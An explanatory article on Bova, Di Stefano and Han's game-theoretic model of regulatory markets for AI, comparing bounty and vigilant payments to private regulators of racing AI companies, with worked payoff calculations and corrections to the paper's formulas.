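# "Both Eyes Open": Bova, Di Stefano and Han's game-theoretic model of regulatory markets for AI

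## The regulatory market proposal and the AI race model behind the paper

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a mathematical model of a regulatory market for AI, a scheme in which government sets safety outcomes and requires companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The researchers, all at Teesside University in England, wanted to know how government should pay those regulators. They found that a bounty incentive, which pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, fails to sustain good oversight, but a vigilant incentive, which pays them unless they turn out to have missed unsafe behaviour, can sustain it.

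Bova, Di Stefano and Han released the preprint on 7 March 2023, presented a three-page extended abstract that July at the Artificial Life conference in Sapporo, and published the full article on 7 May 2024 in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity*. The article (Bova 2024) calls the private regulators "auditors", the regulatory market an "auditing ecosystem" and bounty incentives "adversarial incentives". Vigilant incentives keep their name, and the payoffs are the same. The article also adds a short review of existing auditing practices. Governance audits check that a company follows procedures, empirical audits measure what a deployed system does to people, and technical audits look for ways a system can fail. Only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence of risk, and they cost more. The model therefore assumes throughout that, without public money, a good auditor earns less than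 a bad one.

### Clark and Hadfield's proposal

The idea of a regulatory market for AI comes from Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto. Their December 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, starts from an imbalance of money and talent between governments and companies. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Clark and Hadfield argued that governments on such budgets could hardly develop ways of checking AI as fast as companies develop AI, and that self-regulation would leave the job to companies with a conflict of interest. They wanted investors to be able to make money from regulating.

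Their scheme has three actors: governments, private regulators and the companies they oversee. Government decides the outcomes, which for self-driving cars might be a maximum accident rate or a looser principle such as keeping up public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, work out methods for reaching those outcomes and must show that the methods work before they get a licence. Every company in the domain then has to sign a contract with a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulators would have powers over their clients, including fines and compulsory audits. Government in turn audits the regulators, for example by sampling the transactions of banks that one of them oversees, or by trying to break into drone software that another has passed. A regulator that fails can lose its licence. One attraction for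 government is that it would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

In Clark and Hadfield's proposal, companies compare regulators on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they serve the public goal, because the licence should hold every regulator to the same outcomes. Clark and Hadfield hope that competition for clients will push regulators to invest in cheaper and more effective ways of detecting trouble, and will draw safety engineers from AI companies into start-ups.

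The proposal therefore depends heavily on how well government licenses regulators. If government cannot tell which regulators have good methods, companies have every reason to pick a lenient one, and Clark and Hadfield list collusion between regulators and their clients among the main risks. They also worry that where only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may be too little business to keep several regulators competing. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX as cautionary cases.

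Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, published in the Winter 2026 issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*, keep the design and restate the case for it. They argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, and that the industry standards bodies to which governments have mostly turned are not accountable to voters. They call these problems the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. They also work through the example of an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. Government would announce a date by which every developer of the most advanced models needs a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, which deliberately attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would judge the firms that apply for a license, at first by the general principle that their testing must warrant "high confidence" that the model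 gives no such help, and by more specific criteria as it gains experience. Hadfield and Clark concede that no such design can make up for a lack of political will to regulate.

An expert group can misjudge, and probably will in a new field. Bova and colleagues model the extreme case, in which the government cannot see whether a regulator has invested in good tools and staff, and can influence it only through payments.

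### The race between companies

Oversight of this kind is worth paying for only if companies would otherwise skimp on safety. To represent the companies' behaviour, Bova and colleagues borrowed a model that Han had already built with other co-authors. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a preprint that became a journal article in 2020, describes two companies racing through W rounds of development towards a prize B, the value of being first with a powerful AI system in some domain. Each round also brings a small benefit b from intermediate products. A safe company pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids that cost and has a speed advantage s, so it finishes in W/s rounds, but with probability p_r a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

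Two companies of the same kind share the prize. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one gets there first and takes all of it. Han and colleagues average the payoffs over the rounds of the race, and since an unsafe winner needs only W/s rounds, its prize per round is sB/W. When the prize is large compared with the benefits and costs of a single round, the small terms drop out and four payoffs remain:

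| Payoff per round to | if the rival is safe | if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| a safe company | B/2W | 0 |
| an unsafe company | (1 − p_r) · sB/W | (1 − p_r) · sB/2W |

The first threshold comes from comparing a world where everyone is safe with a world where nobody is. Safety is collectively better when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r) · sB/2W. Cancelling B/2W leaves 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

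"Collectively" means the companies' average payoff. This version of the model does not count harm to anyone outside the race, so the threshold is, if anything, lenient.

Han and colleagues do not print the following payoffs, but they follow from the table with values used in their paper (B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6). Two safe companies get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 30 each, so both do better when both are safe. Yet each company does better by skipping safety, whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if the rival is safe, and 30 instead of nothing if the rival is unsafe.

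### How a strategy spreads

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do better instead of calculating which one is best. From time to time, a company looks at another and may imitate it. The chance that it does so is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other company earns and β is the strength of imitation. With β = 0.1, the chance is 73 per cent if the other company earns 10 more and 95 per cent if it earns 30 more. If both earn the same, the chance is 50 per cent for any β.

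Imitation cannintroduce a strategy that nobody is using, so the model also includes mutation, in which a player occasionally tries a random strategy. Han and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that a new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one appears. The probability that it takes over is its fixation probability. In a population of 100 where strategies make no difference to earnings, this is 1 in 100. For a lone unsafe company among 99 safe ones, with the payoffs above and β = 0.1, it is roughly 65 per cent (again calculated from the paper's formula, not stated in the paper). The chance of a lone safe company converting 99 unsafe ones is close to zero.

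Because takeovers are quick and mutations rare, nearly everyone follows the same strategy nearly all the time, and the population jumps from one uniform state to another. The stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. A share of 90 per cent for "unsafe" means that the whole population is unsafe 90 per cent of the time, not that nine companies in ten are unsafe on any given day.

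One more idea gives the second threshold. Suppose the risk of disaster rises to 0.7. Skipping safety against a safe rival now earns 45, less than the 50 from staying safe, so a safe pair has no reason to change. An unsafe pair has none either, since each earns 22.5 and would get nothing by turning safe alone. Both outcomes are stable, and what matters is which one the copying process favours. A strategy is risk-dominant when it is more likely to invade the other than the other is to invade it. In a large population this is the strategy that earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be of either kind. Here safety scores 50 + 0 and skipping it scores 45 + 22.5, so the unsafe strategy still wins. In general, safety is risk-dominant when B/2W + 0 is greater than (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W). The right-hand side adds up to (1 − p_r) · 3sB/2W, and so the condition is

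p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Bova and colleagues restate both thresholds using p, the chance that no disaster happens, but write the inequalities the wrong way round, as p > 1/s and p > 1/(3s). The error remains in the journal article. It doesn't affect their results, because the parameter values they place between the two thresholds do lie there.

### Three zones

For s = 1.5, the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 divide the levels of risk into three zones. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone, where disaster is so likely that companies choose safety without being regulated. The range below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where companies skip safety and welfare, by the model's measure, is higher as a result. The range between them is the dilemma zone, where companies would together gain from safety but competition leads them to skip it. Regulation helps only in the dilemma zone.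 It changes nothing in the compliance zone, and in the innovation zone it slows companies down when society would gain from their taking the risk, which Han, Bova and their co-authors call overregulation. Both thresholds rise when skipping safety speeds companies up more. At s = 3, the dilemma zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89.

The dilemma zone grows with the number of competitors. With five teams and s = 1.5, its upper edge rises from 0.78 to 0.94 while the lower edge does not change, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. Letting the disaster hit safe rivals as well changes neither edge, because a safe company with an unsafe rival already had almost nothing to lose. It also makes no difference if some companies start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

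In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe company may be found out, but it then loses only that round's benefit b, or b for several rounds. The weakness of this penalty is that it leaves the prize unaffected. When the prize matters most, the penalty is negligible and the detection probability drops out of both thresholds, so a regulator could catch every unsafe company without deterring any. Bova and colleagues had to change this before they could study regulators. In their version, a company that gets caught has to slow down and may lose the race.

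All of this holds for short races with a large prize. If the prize is so far off that the benefits of each round outweigh it, detection matters instead of speed. Han and colleagues find conditions in this case under which society would gain from more risk-taking than companies choose. Bova and colleagues stay with the short race, setting B/W at 100 and b at 4.

### Adding a regulator that moves first

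Bova and colleagues add a population of 50 regulators to the population of 50 companies. Members of each population copy the more successful members of their own group. A regulator first decides whether to be high-quality or low-quality. The companies see that decision and then choose how safe to be.

Because the players move in order, one can also solve the game by backward induction, working out the last mover's best reply to every possible earlier move and then the previous mover's best choice given those replies. If companies would be safe under a high-quality regulator and unsafe under a low-quality one, a far-sighted regulator anticipates this and chooses the quality that gives it the higher payoff.

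Bova and colleagues use both backward induction and an evolutionary method. They defend the evolutionary method's assumption of imitation by arguing that companies do not know what a new technology is worth and regulators do not know how hard it will be to evaluate, so both will experiment and copy. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this assumption may fit large developers of language models less well, since they probably look further ahead than small companies. Regulators would also find these developers' systems the hardest to check, so it is useful to have the backward-induction result alongside the evolutionary one.

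## March 2023: paying regulators for catches, or paying them unless they miss

In Bova and colleagues' game, two competing companies share one regulator. The companies see whether the regulator is high-quality, meaning that it has paid for good evaluation tools and staff, and then each follows one of three strategies. An always safe company takes safety measures under any regulator, an always unsafe company never takes them, and a conditionally safe company takes them only when the regulator is high-quality. The government then pays the regulator under whichever scheme is in force.

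### How companies respond to each kind of regulator

A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to a fraction φ of the safe speed. Bova and colleagues mostly set φ at 0.5, so a caught company moves at half the speed of a safe rival and still has a one-in-three chance of beating it to the prize.

Their main example lies in the dilemma zone. The risk of disaster is 0.6, the speed advantage is 1.5, the prize per round (B/W) is 100 and safety costs a company 1 per round. A high-quality regulator has a detection rate of 0.6 and a low-quality one detects nothing. The paper gives formulas for the companies' payoffs, which come to the following (rounded) with these values:

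| Payoff per round to | Low-quality regulator, safe rival | Low-quality regulator, unsafe rival | High-quality regulator, safe rival | High-quality regulator, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a safe company | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| an unsafe company | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

The 44, for example, is the sum of 24 and 20. An unsafe company escapes detection with probability 0.4 and then avoids disaster with probability 0.4. It collects 150 if it does both, which adds 24 to its average payoff. The regulator catches it with probability 0.6, and it then has a one-in-three chance of winning 100, which adds the other 20.

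Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by being unsafe under a low-quality regulator and more by being safe under a high-quality one. Much of the change comes from the payoff to a safe company with an unsafe rival, which rises from −1 to 39. Without detection, that company pays for safety and wins nothing, but with a high-quality regulator it has a real chance of the prize.

The table corrects an error in the published payoff for an unsafe company facing a safe one. Bova and colleagues leave out the speed advantage s, which Han and colleagues include in the original race model. Without it, the unsafe company's payoff would fall from 60 to 40, below the 49 from staying safe, and neither of two safe companies would have a reason to become unsafe, even with no oversight. The paper's text also gives a caught company's chance of overtaking a safe one as φ/(φ + s), but its payoff table has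 φ/(φ + 1), which is correct because the safe rival's speed is 1. Both errors appear in the preprint and the journal article, and correcting them does not change the conclusions.

### What regulators earn

Without government money, a low-quality regulator makes a profit of 0 and a high-quality one makes −1. Bova and colleagues justify this gap by the cost of talent and equipment, and by their expectation that companies will pay more to regulators who will judge them favourably. A flat payment to every regulator would not help because it would leave the gap unchanged.

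In the example, government offers a payment g of 1.2, either as a bounty for a catch or as a vigilant payment that it takes back if an unsafe company gets past the regulator. Net of the cost of quality, regulators then earn:

| If companies are | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
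| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| conditionally safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A high-quality regulator facing unsafe companies expects to earn 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 in bounties, 0.28 less than its costs. Under the vigilant incentive it expects only 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.43. The 0.6 detection rate is squared because the regulator oversees two companies and keeps its money only if it catches both.

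Bova and colleagues concede that bounties are appealing because government pays only for results and regulators compete to have the best tools. Other models, such as the one in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), also use bounties. The problem arises when companies are conditionally safe, meaning they behave safely only in front of a high-quality regulator. That regulator catches nobody, so it earns no bounty for the 1 it spent. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator receives 1.2 for having deterred them, while a low-quality regulator misses their unsafe behaviour and loses its payment.

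To find how large the vigilant payment must be, write r_h and r_l for the two regulators' profits without government money and p_l for the low-quality regulator's detection rate. Facing conditionally safe companies, a high-quality regulator earns r_h + g and a low-quality one earns r_l + g · p_l². Quality pays if r_h + g > r_l + g · p_l², that is, if

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

With the values above, the condition is g > 1. The payment has to cover the extra cost of being a good regulator, and Bova and colleagues set it slightly higher so that regulators learn faster.

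No such threshold exists for the bounty. A high-quality regulator earns r_h, since it has nobody to catch, and a low-quality one earns r_l + g · p_l. Because r_h is smaller than r_l, raising the bounty g cannot make high-quality regulators earn more than low-quality ones. If low-quality regulators catch anyone, a bigger bounty widens the gap, because companies misbehave only under them and so only they collect it.

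*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economics paper, studies a similar problem in law enforcement. An authority sees how many offenders its agent has detected, but not how hard the agent looked or how many offenders there were. If several levels of effort would lead to the same count, the authority can induce only the lowest of them. In Bova and colleagues' model, a good regulator that deters everyone and a bad one that notices nothing both report zero catches. The vigilant incentive avoids this problem by depending instead on whether unsafe behaviour got through. The law enforcement result reverses if the agent strongly wants to curb crime for its own sake, and the authority can then induce only high effort. Bova and colleagues' regulators, however, care only about money, so this reversal doesn't apply to them.

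### How behaviour spreads

The comparison so far assumes that companies are conditionally safe. In the evolutionary version of the model, that strategy has to spread by imitation like any other. With two kinds of regulator and three kinds of company, there are six possible states in which all regulators are of one kind and all companies are of one kind. Because mutations are rare, the process moves between these states when either all the regulators or all the companies switch, but not both at once.

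Under the bounty, suppose that all regulators start out high-quality and all companies unsafe. Companies soon become always safe or conditionally safe, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch, so they stop investing. Any companies that had become always safe then start cutting corners, because they earn more that way. Regulators end up low-quality, and companies end up either always unsafe or conditionally safe. Companies behave and earn the same under either strategy when the regulator is low-quality, so they can drift between the two, but no regulator gains by investing in either case. The process almost never leaves these two states. Bova and colleagues find that in the long run no regulator invests and companies behave as they would have without a regulatory market.

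Under the vigilant incentive, low-quality regulators facing conditionally safe companies have a reason to improve, since that raises their earnings from 0 to 0.2. The most common state becomes the one with high-quality regulators and conditionally safe companies. This state is not permanent, because always safe and conditionally safe companies behave identically while regulators are high-quality, so chance alone can replace conditionally safe companies with always safe ones. Once all companies are safe whatever the regulator does, there is no unsafe behaviour to miss. A low-quality regulator then keeps the full 1.2, against 0.2 for a high-quality one, so regulators become complacent and companies start skipping safety again.

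If companies become conditionally safe at this point, regulators quickly return to investing. Recovery takes much longer if companies become always unsafe, because a regulator that improves alone sees its payoff fall from 0 to −0.57. Recovery then depends on companies drifting to the conditional strategy by chance, and in a population of 50, a strategy adopted by a single company has only a 1 in 50 chance of spreading to all the others.

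Solving the six-state chain with the payoffs above gives an estimate of how much these lapses matter. With the paper's imitation strength of 0.02 for companies, and regulators that always copy a better-paid strategy, companies are safe about two-thirds of the time under the vigilant incentive and almost never under the bounty. These figures are not from the paper. Regulators need a stronger tendency to imitate because their payoffs differ by only about 1, so at 0.02 they would hardly respond to money. Backward induction misses the third of the time that companies are unsafe under the vigilant incentive, because a far-sighted regulator facing conditionally safe companies would invest and keep investing.

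### Would a larger bounty work?

At g = 1.2, a high-quality regulator loses 0.28 under the bounty even if every company is unsafe, which is the best case for a bounty hunter. Investing in quality would pay off in that case only if the bounty exceeded 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The simulated regulators would therefore have stayed low-quality even if companies had ignored them. This makes the simulations a poor test of Bova and colleagues' explanation that regulators first invest to catch unsafe companies, then stop investing once they have deterred them.

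Bova and colleagues argue that bounties would do no better even if government expected to spend as much on them as on vigilant payments, because bounties cannot change companies' behaviour. They think this result is unlikely to change without a very different model.

Backward induction supports the view that a larger bounty would not sustain good oversight. When companies are conditionally safe, a high-quality regulator catches no one and earns no bounty, whatever its size. But the evolutionary model does not start from conditionally safe companies. Regulators facing always unsafe companies would begin to invest if the bounty were above 1.67, but not at 1.2. A simulation would have to show that this improvement in oversight does not last.

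The conclusion about bounties seems right for this example, although the published simulations do not test it properly. In the same six-state chain, companies are unsafe at least 95 per cent of the time with any bounty above 1.67 (again a calculation from the paper's formulas). When regulators invest, companies become safe, and regulators then stop investing because there are few unsafe companies left to catch. Most of the time, regulators are low-quality and companies are conditionally safe, meaning that they would be safe if a good regulator appeared. A regulator that became good would therefore earn nothing by it.

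It does depend on companies seeing the regulator's quality before they act. In inspection games, a standard model of policing, both sides often choose without seeing what the other has done. Rauhut (2015) explains in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* that each side then tries to outsmart the other, and that each side's incentives affect only the other's behaviour. So harsher punishment leads to fewer inspections instead of fewer crimes, while paying inspectors more should reduce crime.

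With Bova and colleagues' numbers, large bounties would be useful if companies could not observe a regulator's quality. The two sides would then be in balance when investing just broke even for a regulator, which happens when a share 1/(0.6g) of companies is unsafe, where g is the bounty. That share is 83 per cent for a bounty of 2 and 33 per cent for a bounty of 5. The assumption that companies can observe quality is reasonable, because a company that hires its own regulator and goes through its tests will probably learn how good the regulator is. But the assumption matters a great deal, and it would be weaker for a regulator that tested systems without warning or kept its methods secret.

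### Checks in the appendix

In the journal article's appendix, government splits the payment of 1.2 between the two schemes. The market for good oversight collapses if 20 per cent is paid as a bounty, but survives and works slightly less well if 10 per cent is. Bova and colleagues take this as further evidence against bounties.

The payment threshold explains both results. A high-quality regulator earns no bounties from conditionally safe companies, so the vigilant payment must cover the extra cost of 1. With a total payment of 1.2, a 20 per cent bounty share leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, which is too little, and a 10 per cent share leaves 1.08, which is enough. The market fails once the bounty share exceeds one-sixth. With a total of 2, the bounty share could be as high as half. The appendix therefore shows that a bounty is a poor replacement for vigilant payment when the total barely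 exceeds the extra cost, not that the two schemes are incompatible.

Bova and colleagues do not examine adding a bounty to the vigilant payment, but it might help. With both set at 1.2, a high-quality regulator facing always unsafe companies would earn about 0.15 instead of losing 0.57, so regulators would no longer have to wait for companies to drift before investing. In the six-state chain, companies would be safe 95 per cent of the time, up from about two-thirds. Government would seldom have to pay the bounty, because companies would seldom be unsafe. However, regulators would also have more reason to pursue companies where the risk is low, which would increase overregulation.

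Bova and colleagues vary the profit gap between good and bad regulators. If the gap is zero, high-quality regulators become the norm both inside and outside the dilemma zone. A small gap makes the vigilant incentive more effective than in the main example, and a gap larger than the payment makes it fail, as the threshold implies. The problem arises if low-quality work is more profitable, even if high-quality regulators don't make a loss. They note that the gap might be smaller than they assume, for instance if companies paid extra for a prestigious regulator because it helped them win users' trust.

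In another check, low-quality regulators detect some unsafe behaviour. The vigilant incentive is then less effective, because these regulators sometimes keep their payment by luck. The formula gives a minimum payment of 1.10 at a detection rate of 0.3 and 1.33 at a rate of 0.5. A payment of 1.2 stops being enough at a rate of about 0.41. This does little harm in the main example, because at about 0.42 companies would choose safety under a low-quality regulator anyway. Good regulators also add less when bad ones already catch a fair number of unsafe companies.

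### False accusations, hostility and bug bounties

Bova and colleagues expect some readers to want to try bounties, since government pays nothing unless a regulator catches someone. They give two more reasons against bounties. A regulator that earns money only from catches has a motive to invent or exaggerate them, especially when companies are behaving well and there is nothing real to find. False accusations would ruin the regulators' reputation and might encourage companies to be unsafe, since being safe would no longer protect them. The model doesn't include false accusations, so it probably understates the case against large bounties, including those paid on top of a vigilant payment.

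Their other worry is that regulators could become the companies' adversaries. Many advocates of AI safety work inside AI companies, and hostility could make it harder for the two sides to agree about risks. Companies might also retaliate by denouncing regulators in public. This argument is more speculative, and it applies to some extent to any regulator that can slow a company down. Bova and colleagues do not want regulators to be too friendly with companies either, since collusion could hide unacceptable behaviour.

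Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn that a reputation system can unintentionally work like a bounty. If regulators gain trust, and therefore future work, mainly by exposing unsafe companies, regulators who quietly deter bad behaviour will seem to have achieved little.

Bug bounties seem to be a counterexample, but their incentives differ from those in the model. Many technology companies pay outside researchers who report security flaws, and OpenAI started such a programme in 2023 through the platform Bugcrowd. Bova and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes keep finding flaws for about the cost of a few extra software engineers. The company itself offers the reward, and it usually faces no punishment for a flaw beyond the modest cost of repairing it, so it has little reason to behave differently depending on how skilled the researchers are. More skilled researchers also tend to earn more,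 whereas in the model good regulators earn less than bad ones.

Bug bounties are not designed to show that a company complies with a safety standard, and they may miss problems in an AI system's basic design. Bova and colleagues expect bug bounties to run into the same difficulty as other bounty incentives if a regulator starts using the results directly to penalise companies or restrict their products.

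## How much to pay, and whether government should regulate directly

A vigilant payment has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator, but Bova and colleagues find that government can also pay too much. They calculate expected welfare, meaning what the companies earn, for a range of payments and detection rates. They average over races with a speed advantage s from 1 to 5 and a risk of disaster from 0 to 1, treating every combination as equally likely. Welfare jumps when the payment g passes 1 and falls again when g is too high.

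### The size of the payment

The jump at a payment of 1 is the threshold from the main example, below which regulators stop investing. The fall at high payments comes from overregulation. Where the risk is low and the speed advantage large, companies keep skipping safety even under a high-quality regulator, because the gamble is still worth taking. At a detection rate of 0.6, that regulator keeps its payment only 36 per cent of the time, so with a payment g of 1.2 it loses money and stops investing. Once the payment exceeds about 2.78, 0.36g is greater than 1, and regulators invest whether or not they deter anyone. They then catch and slow companies in races where, by this measure, society gains from the risk.

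Bova and colleagues illustrate the change with a payment of 2, and report that regulators then invest even when companies are always unsafe. Their payoff formula does not give this result, because a high-quality regulator facing unsafe companies still loses 0.28 at that payment. The result would follow if the regulator kept its payment with probability 0.6 instead of 0.6², so the simulation may have used a different formula from the printed one. The direction of the effect is the same under both formulas.

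A low payment avoids most overregulation but leaves some companies unsafe in the dilemma zone. Bova and colleagues suggest closing that gap cheaply by adding voluntary safety agreements, in which companies promise to follow safety norms and accept punishment if they break them. In earlier modelling, Han and other co-authors found that such agreements can raise compliance without overregulation. Private regulators could enforce the agreements, and their better detection would make companies' promises more credible. But companies have no reason to make these agreements cover harm to outsiders, so government targets would still have to do that.

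### Detection rates and penalties

Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 0.6 best aligns what companies do with what society prefers. Without detection, the dilemma zone covers races in which (1 − p_r)s lies between 1/3 and 1. Detection narrows it by raising the lower figure, below which companies choose safety. Using the corrected payoffs, a caught company slowed to half speed (φ = 0.5) and no allowance for the small cost of safety, companies choose safety under a regulator with detection rate p_h when

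(1 − p_r)s < (3 − p_h)(1 + p_h) / [3(3 + p_h)(1 − p_h)].

The paper does not print this condition, but it follows from the same risk-dominance comparison as before. For a speed advantage of 1.5 it gives:

| Detection rate | Companies choose safety if the risk of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 (they are always safe) |

Society's threshold is 0.33, so the exact match is at about 0.65, close to the published figure. At 0.8, companies would play safe even if skipping safety carried no risk.

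A harsher penalty lowers the detection rate that regulators need. If a caught company has to leave the race (φ = 0), the two thresholds match at a detection rate of about 0.45. If it only has to slow down to the speed of a safe company (φ = 1), they match at about 0.83. Bova and colleagues expect real detection rates to be on the low side, which favours a stiff penalty. But they consider φ = 0 implausible because companies with a strong foothold are hard to bar from a market, and they cite Microsoft, which still operates in the markets where it faced antitrust action. As a compromise, they would make a caught company follow past and present safety guidance, which would slow it down but leave it a chance of catching up. They would reserve shutdown for companies that try something truly reckless.

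### How risky the races are

These recommendations depend on which races go into the average. Society prefers risk-taking in about 60 per cent of the races that Bova and colleagues average over. About 27 per cent fall in the dilemma zone, and in the other 13 per cent companies are safe without regulation. (These shares follow from the two thresholds but do not appear in the paper.) Bova and colleagues use this spread to represent a government that knows almost nothing about the technology, not as a forecast. A government that thought high risks more likely would want a larger payment and better detection.

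In an example they call purely illustrative, Bova and colleagues suppose that large language models such as GPT-4 carry a risk of disaster of around 50 per cent, mainly from misinformation. They suppose a speed advantage of around 4, since progress would have been far slower if companies had waited until their models stopped confidently making things up. At s = 4, the dilemma zone covers risks from 0.75 to 0.92, well above the 0.5 in this example, and they conclude that a regulatory market would mainly bring overregulation. Two unsafe companies would earn 100 each per round, compared with 49 each if both were safe. The risk counts as worth taking only because this version of the model leaves out harm to anyone but the unsafe company.

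Bova and colleagues agree that this is unrealistic and relax it in two ways. In the first, a disaster hits every company, for instance by provoking a government backlash or a collapse in investment. The dilemma zone grows, but regulators also find it easier to deter unsafe behaviour. The paper gives no formula for this case, but if we assume that two unsafe companies keep their winnings only when both avoid disaster, the lower edge of the dilemma zone drops from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/√s. For s = 4, it drops from 0.75 to 0.50, which puts the language-model example right on the edge.

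The second change adds externalities, meaning harm to people outside the race. When these equal 20 per cent of society's benefit from getting new AI capabilities as soon as possible, the regulatory market improves welfare by much more. Once externalities are large enough, Bova and colleagues no longer consider overregulation an important concern, and they would accept larger payments and higher detection rates.

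Beliefs about how risk is related to speed also matter. If skipping more safety work makes disaster more likely, large speed advantages come with high risks, and many more races fall in the dilemma zone. Bova and colleagues mention this view in a footnote, along with the objection that risk need not rise with speed, because safety work may be better targeted when powerful systems are closer.

### Government as the regulator

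Government could instead spend the money on its own regulator. Bova and colleagues model this regulator as always high-quality, with the same detection rate of 0.6. Because its quality never lapses, it removes all unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone. But it also punishes companies where society would prefer them to take risks, which causes what Bova and colleagues call a "massive loss in welfare". Private regulators do much less damage there, they write, "because they can fail". When private regulators cannot deter companies or catch them all, they lose their payments and stop investing.

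The size of the trade-off shows up in the two examples already described. The figures are companies' average earnings per round, calculated from the corrected payoffs and the six-state chain, with g at 1.2 for the market:

| | Risk 0.6, speed advantage 1.5 (dilemma zone) | Risk 0.5, speed advantage 4 (language-model example) |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 30 | 100 |
| Regulatory market | 43 | 98 |
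| Government regulator | 49 | 70 |

Averaged over the whole range of races, companies earn about 80 per round with no regulation. A regulator that was always high-quality would add about 4 to that by making companies safer and subtract about 20 by slowing them down, so the finding is sound on the paper's own terms. Most of the loss comes from races with low risk and a large speed advantage, where earnings are highest.

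Bova and colleagues compare the market with government only on a measure that leaves out harm to outsiders, and large externalities would weaken or reverse their conclusion. In the preprint, they note that adding externalities does not change how the market affects behaviour, because the market does not target them. Private regulators withdraw when companies have a lot to gain from being unsafe, so in the language-model example they would still mostly stay away, however much harm the public suffered. If each unsafe company that escapes detection also imposed an expected cost on outsiders, government would do better than the market in this example once that cost exceeded about 50 per round, half of what the company earns. In the dilemma zone, government already does better without counting that cost.

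The market's ability to fail also depends on regulators being mediocre at detection. A high-quality regulator facing unsafe companies invests when the payment g exceeds 1/p_h², where p_h is its detection rate. This threshold is 2.78 at a detection rate of 0.6, but at rates above about 0.91 a payment of 1.2 is enough. Private regulators with very good tools would therefore overregulate much as government does.

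Bova and colleagues also let private regulators react to what happens, while the government regulator always applies the same scrutiny, so their comparison is between a flexible regulator and a rigid one. A government that kept catching companies without deterring them could notice this and ease off, which is all the private regulators do. It might be slower to do so for political or bureaucratic reasons, but the model doesn't include these.

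However, the assumption of equal detection rates probably overstates how well government would do. Hadfield and Clark think the new technologies needed to regulate AI are unlikely to come from the public sector. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives reasons: the systems change quickly, checking them takes deep specialist knowledge, and auditors often need sustained access to confidential details. It recommends that private auditors evaluate the systems while public authorities set the rules and enforce them as a backstop, partly so that no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight. In the dilemma-zone example, companies choose safety only if the detection rate is about 0.42 or higher. A government regulator with a lower rate would lose its advantage in that example and would still slow down the companies it caught.

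### Finding what regulators miss

A vigilant incentive depends on someone noticing when a regulator has let unsafe behaviour through. In the model, government always notices, which is a strong assumption given that the best private regulators catch only 60 per cent of unsafe companies. It is more plausible because government can check after the event, when an accident or a leak may have exposed the problem, but government will still miss some cases.

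Suppose that government discovers a miss with probability q. A low-quality regulator facing conditionally safe companies then loses its payment with probability q(1 − p_l²) instead of 1 − p_l². For quality to pay, the payment has to satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / [q(1 − p_l²)].

With the paper's values the minimum is 1/q. It is 2 if government finds half of the misses and 10 if it finds a tenth. The payment of 1.2 used throughout the paper stops working once q falls below 83 per cent. (This extension is not in the paper.)

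Larger payments of this kind would be expensive, but they would not cause more overregulation, because the point at which regulators invest regardless of deterrence rises in the same proportion, from 2.78 to 2.78/q. At q = 0.1, government would pay 10 to create an average difference of 1 between what good and bad regulators receive, because a bad regulator would still keep its 10 nine times out of ten.

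Becker and Stigler (1974) studied this problem in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, asking how much to pay officials so that they would not risk their jobs by taking bribes. The less likely a corrupt official is to be caught, the higher the wage has to be, but government can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for the job. The equivalent here would be a licence fee, which could be about 9 for a payment of 10, but a fee that large would keep out the start-ups that Clark and Hadfield hoped to attract.

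Government could also fine regulators. In the journal article's appendix, Bova and colleagues add a penalty of 5 for negligent regulators when a disaster occurs, and low-quality regulators disappear except where the risk is very low. They argue that these fines can be much smaller than those needed to sway AI companies, because a regulator does not compete for the prize. Good regulators must be safe from fines, or nobody would enter the market. They could be safe either because they catch nearly everything or because they can show that they did all they could and were honest about their uncertainty. A fine for each discovered miss could also replace part of the payment. At q = 0.1 and g = 1.2, this fine would have to exceed 8.8.

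Becker and Stigler preferred to reward enforcers for success, which is closer to a bounty. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models both of their options in a game between police and civilians and finds that the right balance of the two minimises theft. This fits the earlier calculation that a bounty may help if government adds it to a sufficient vigilant payment.

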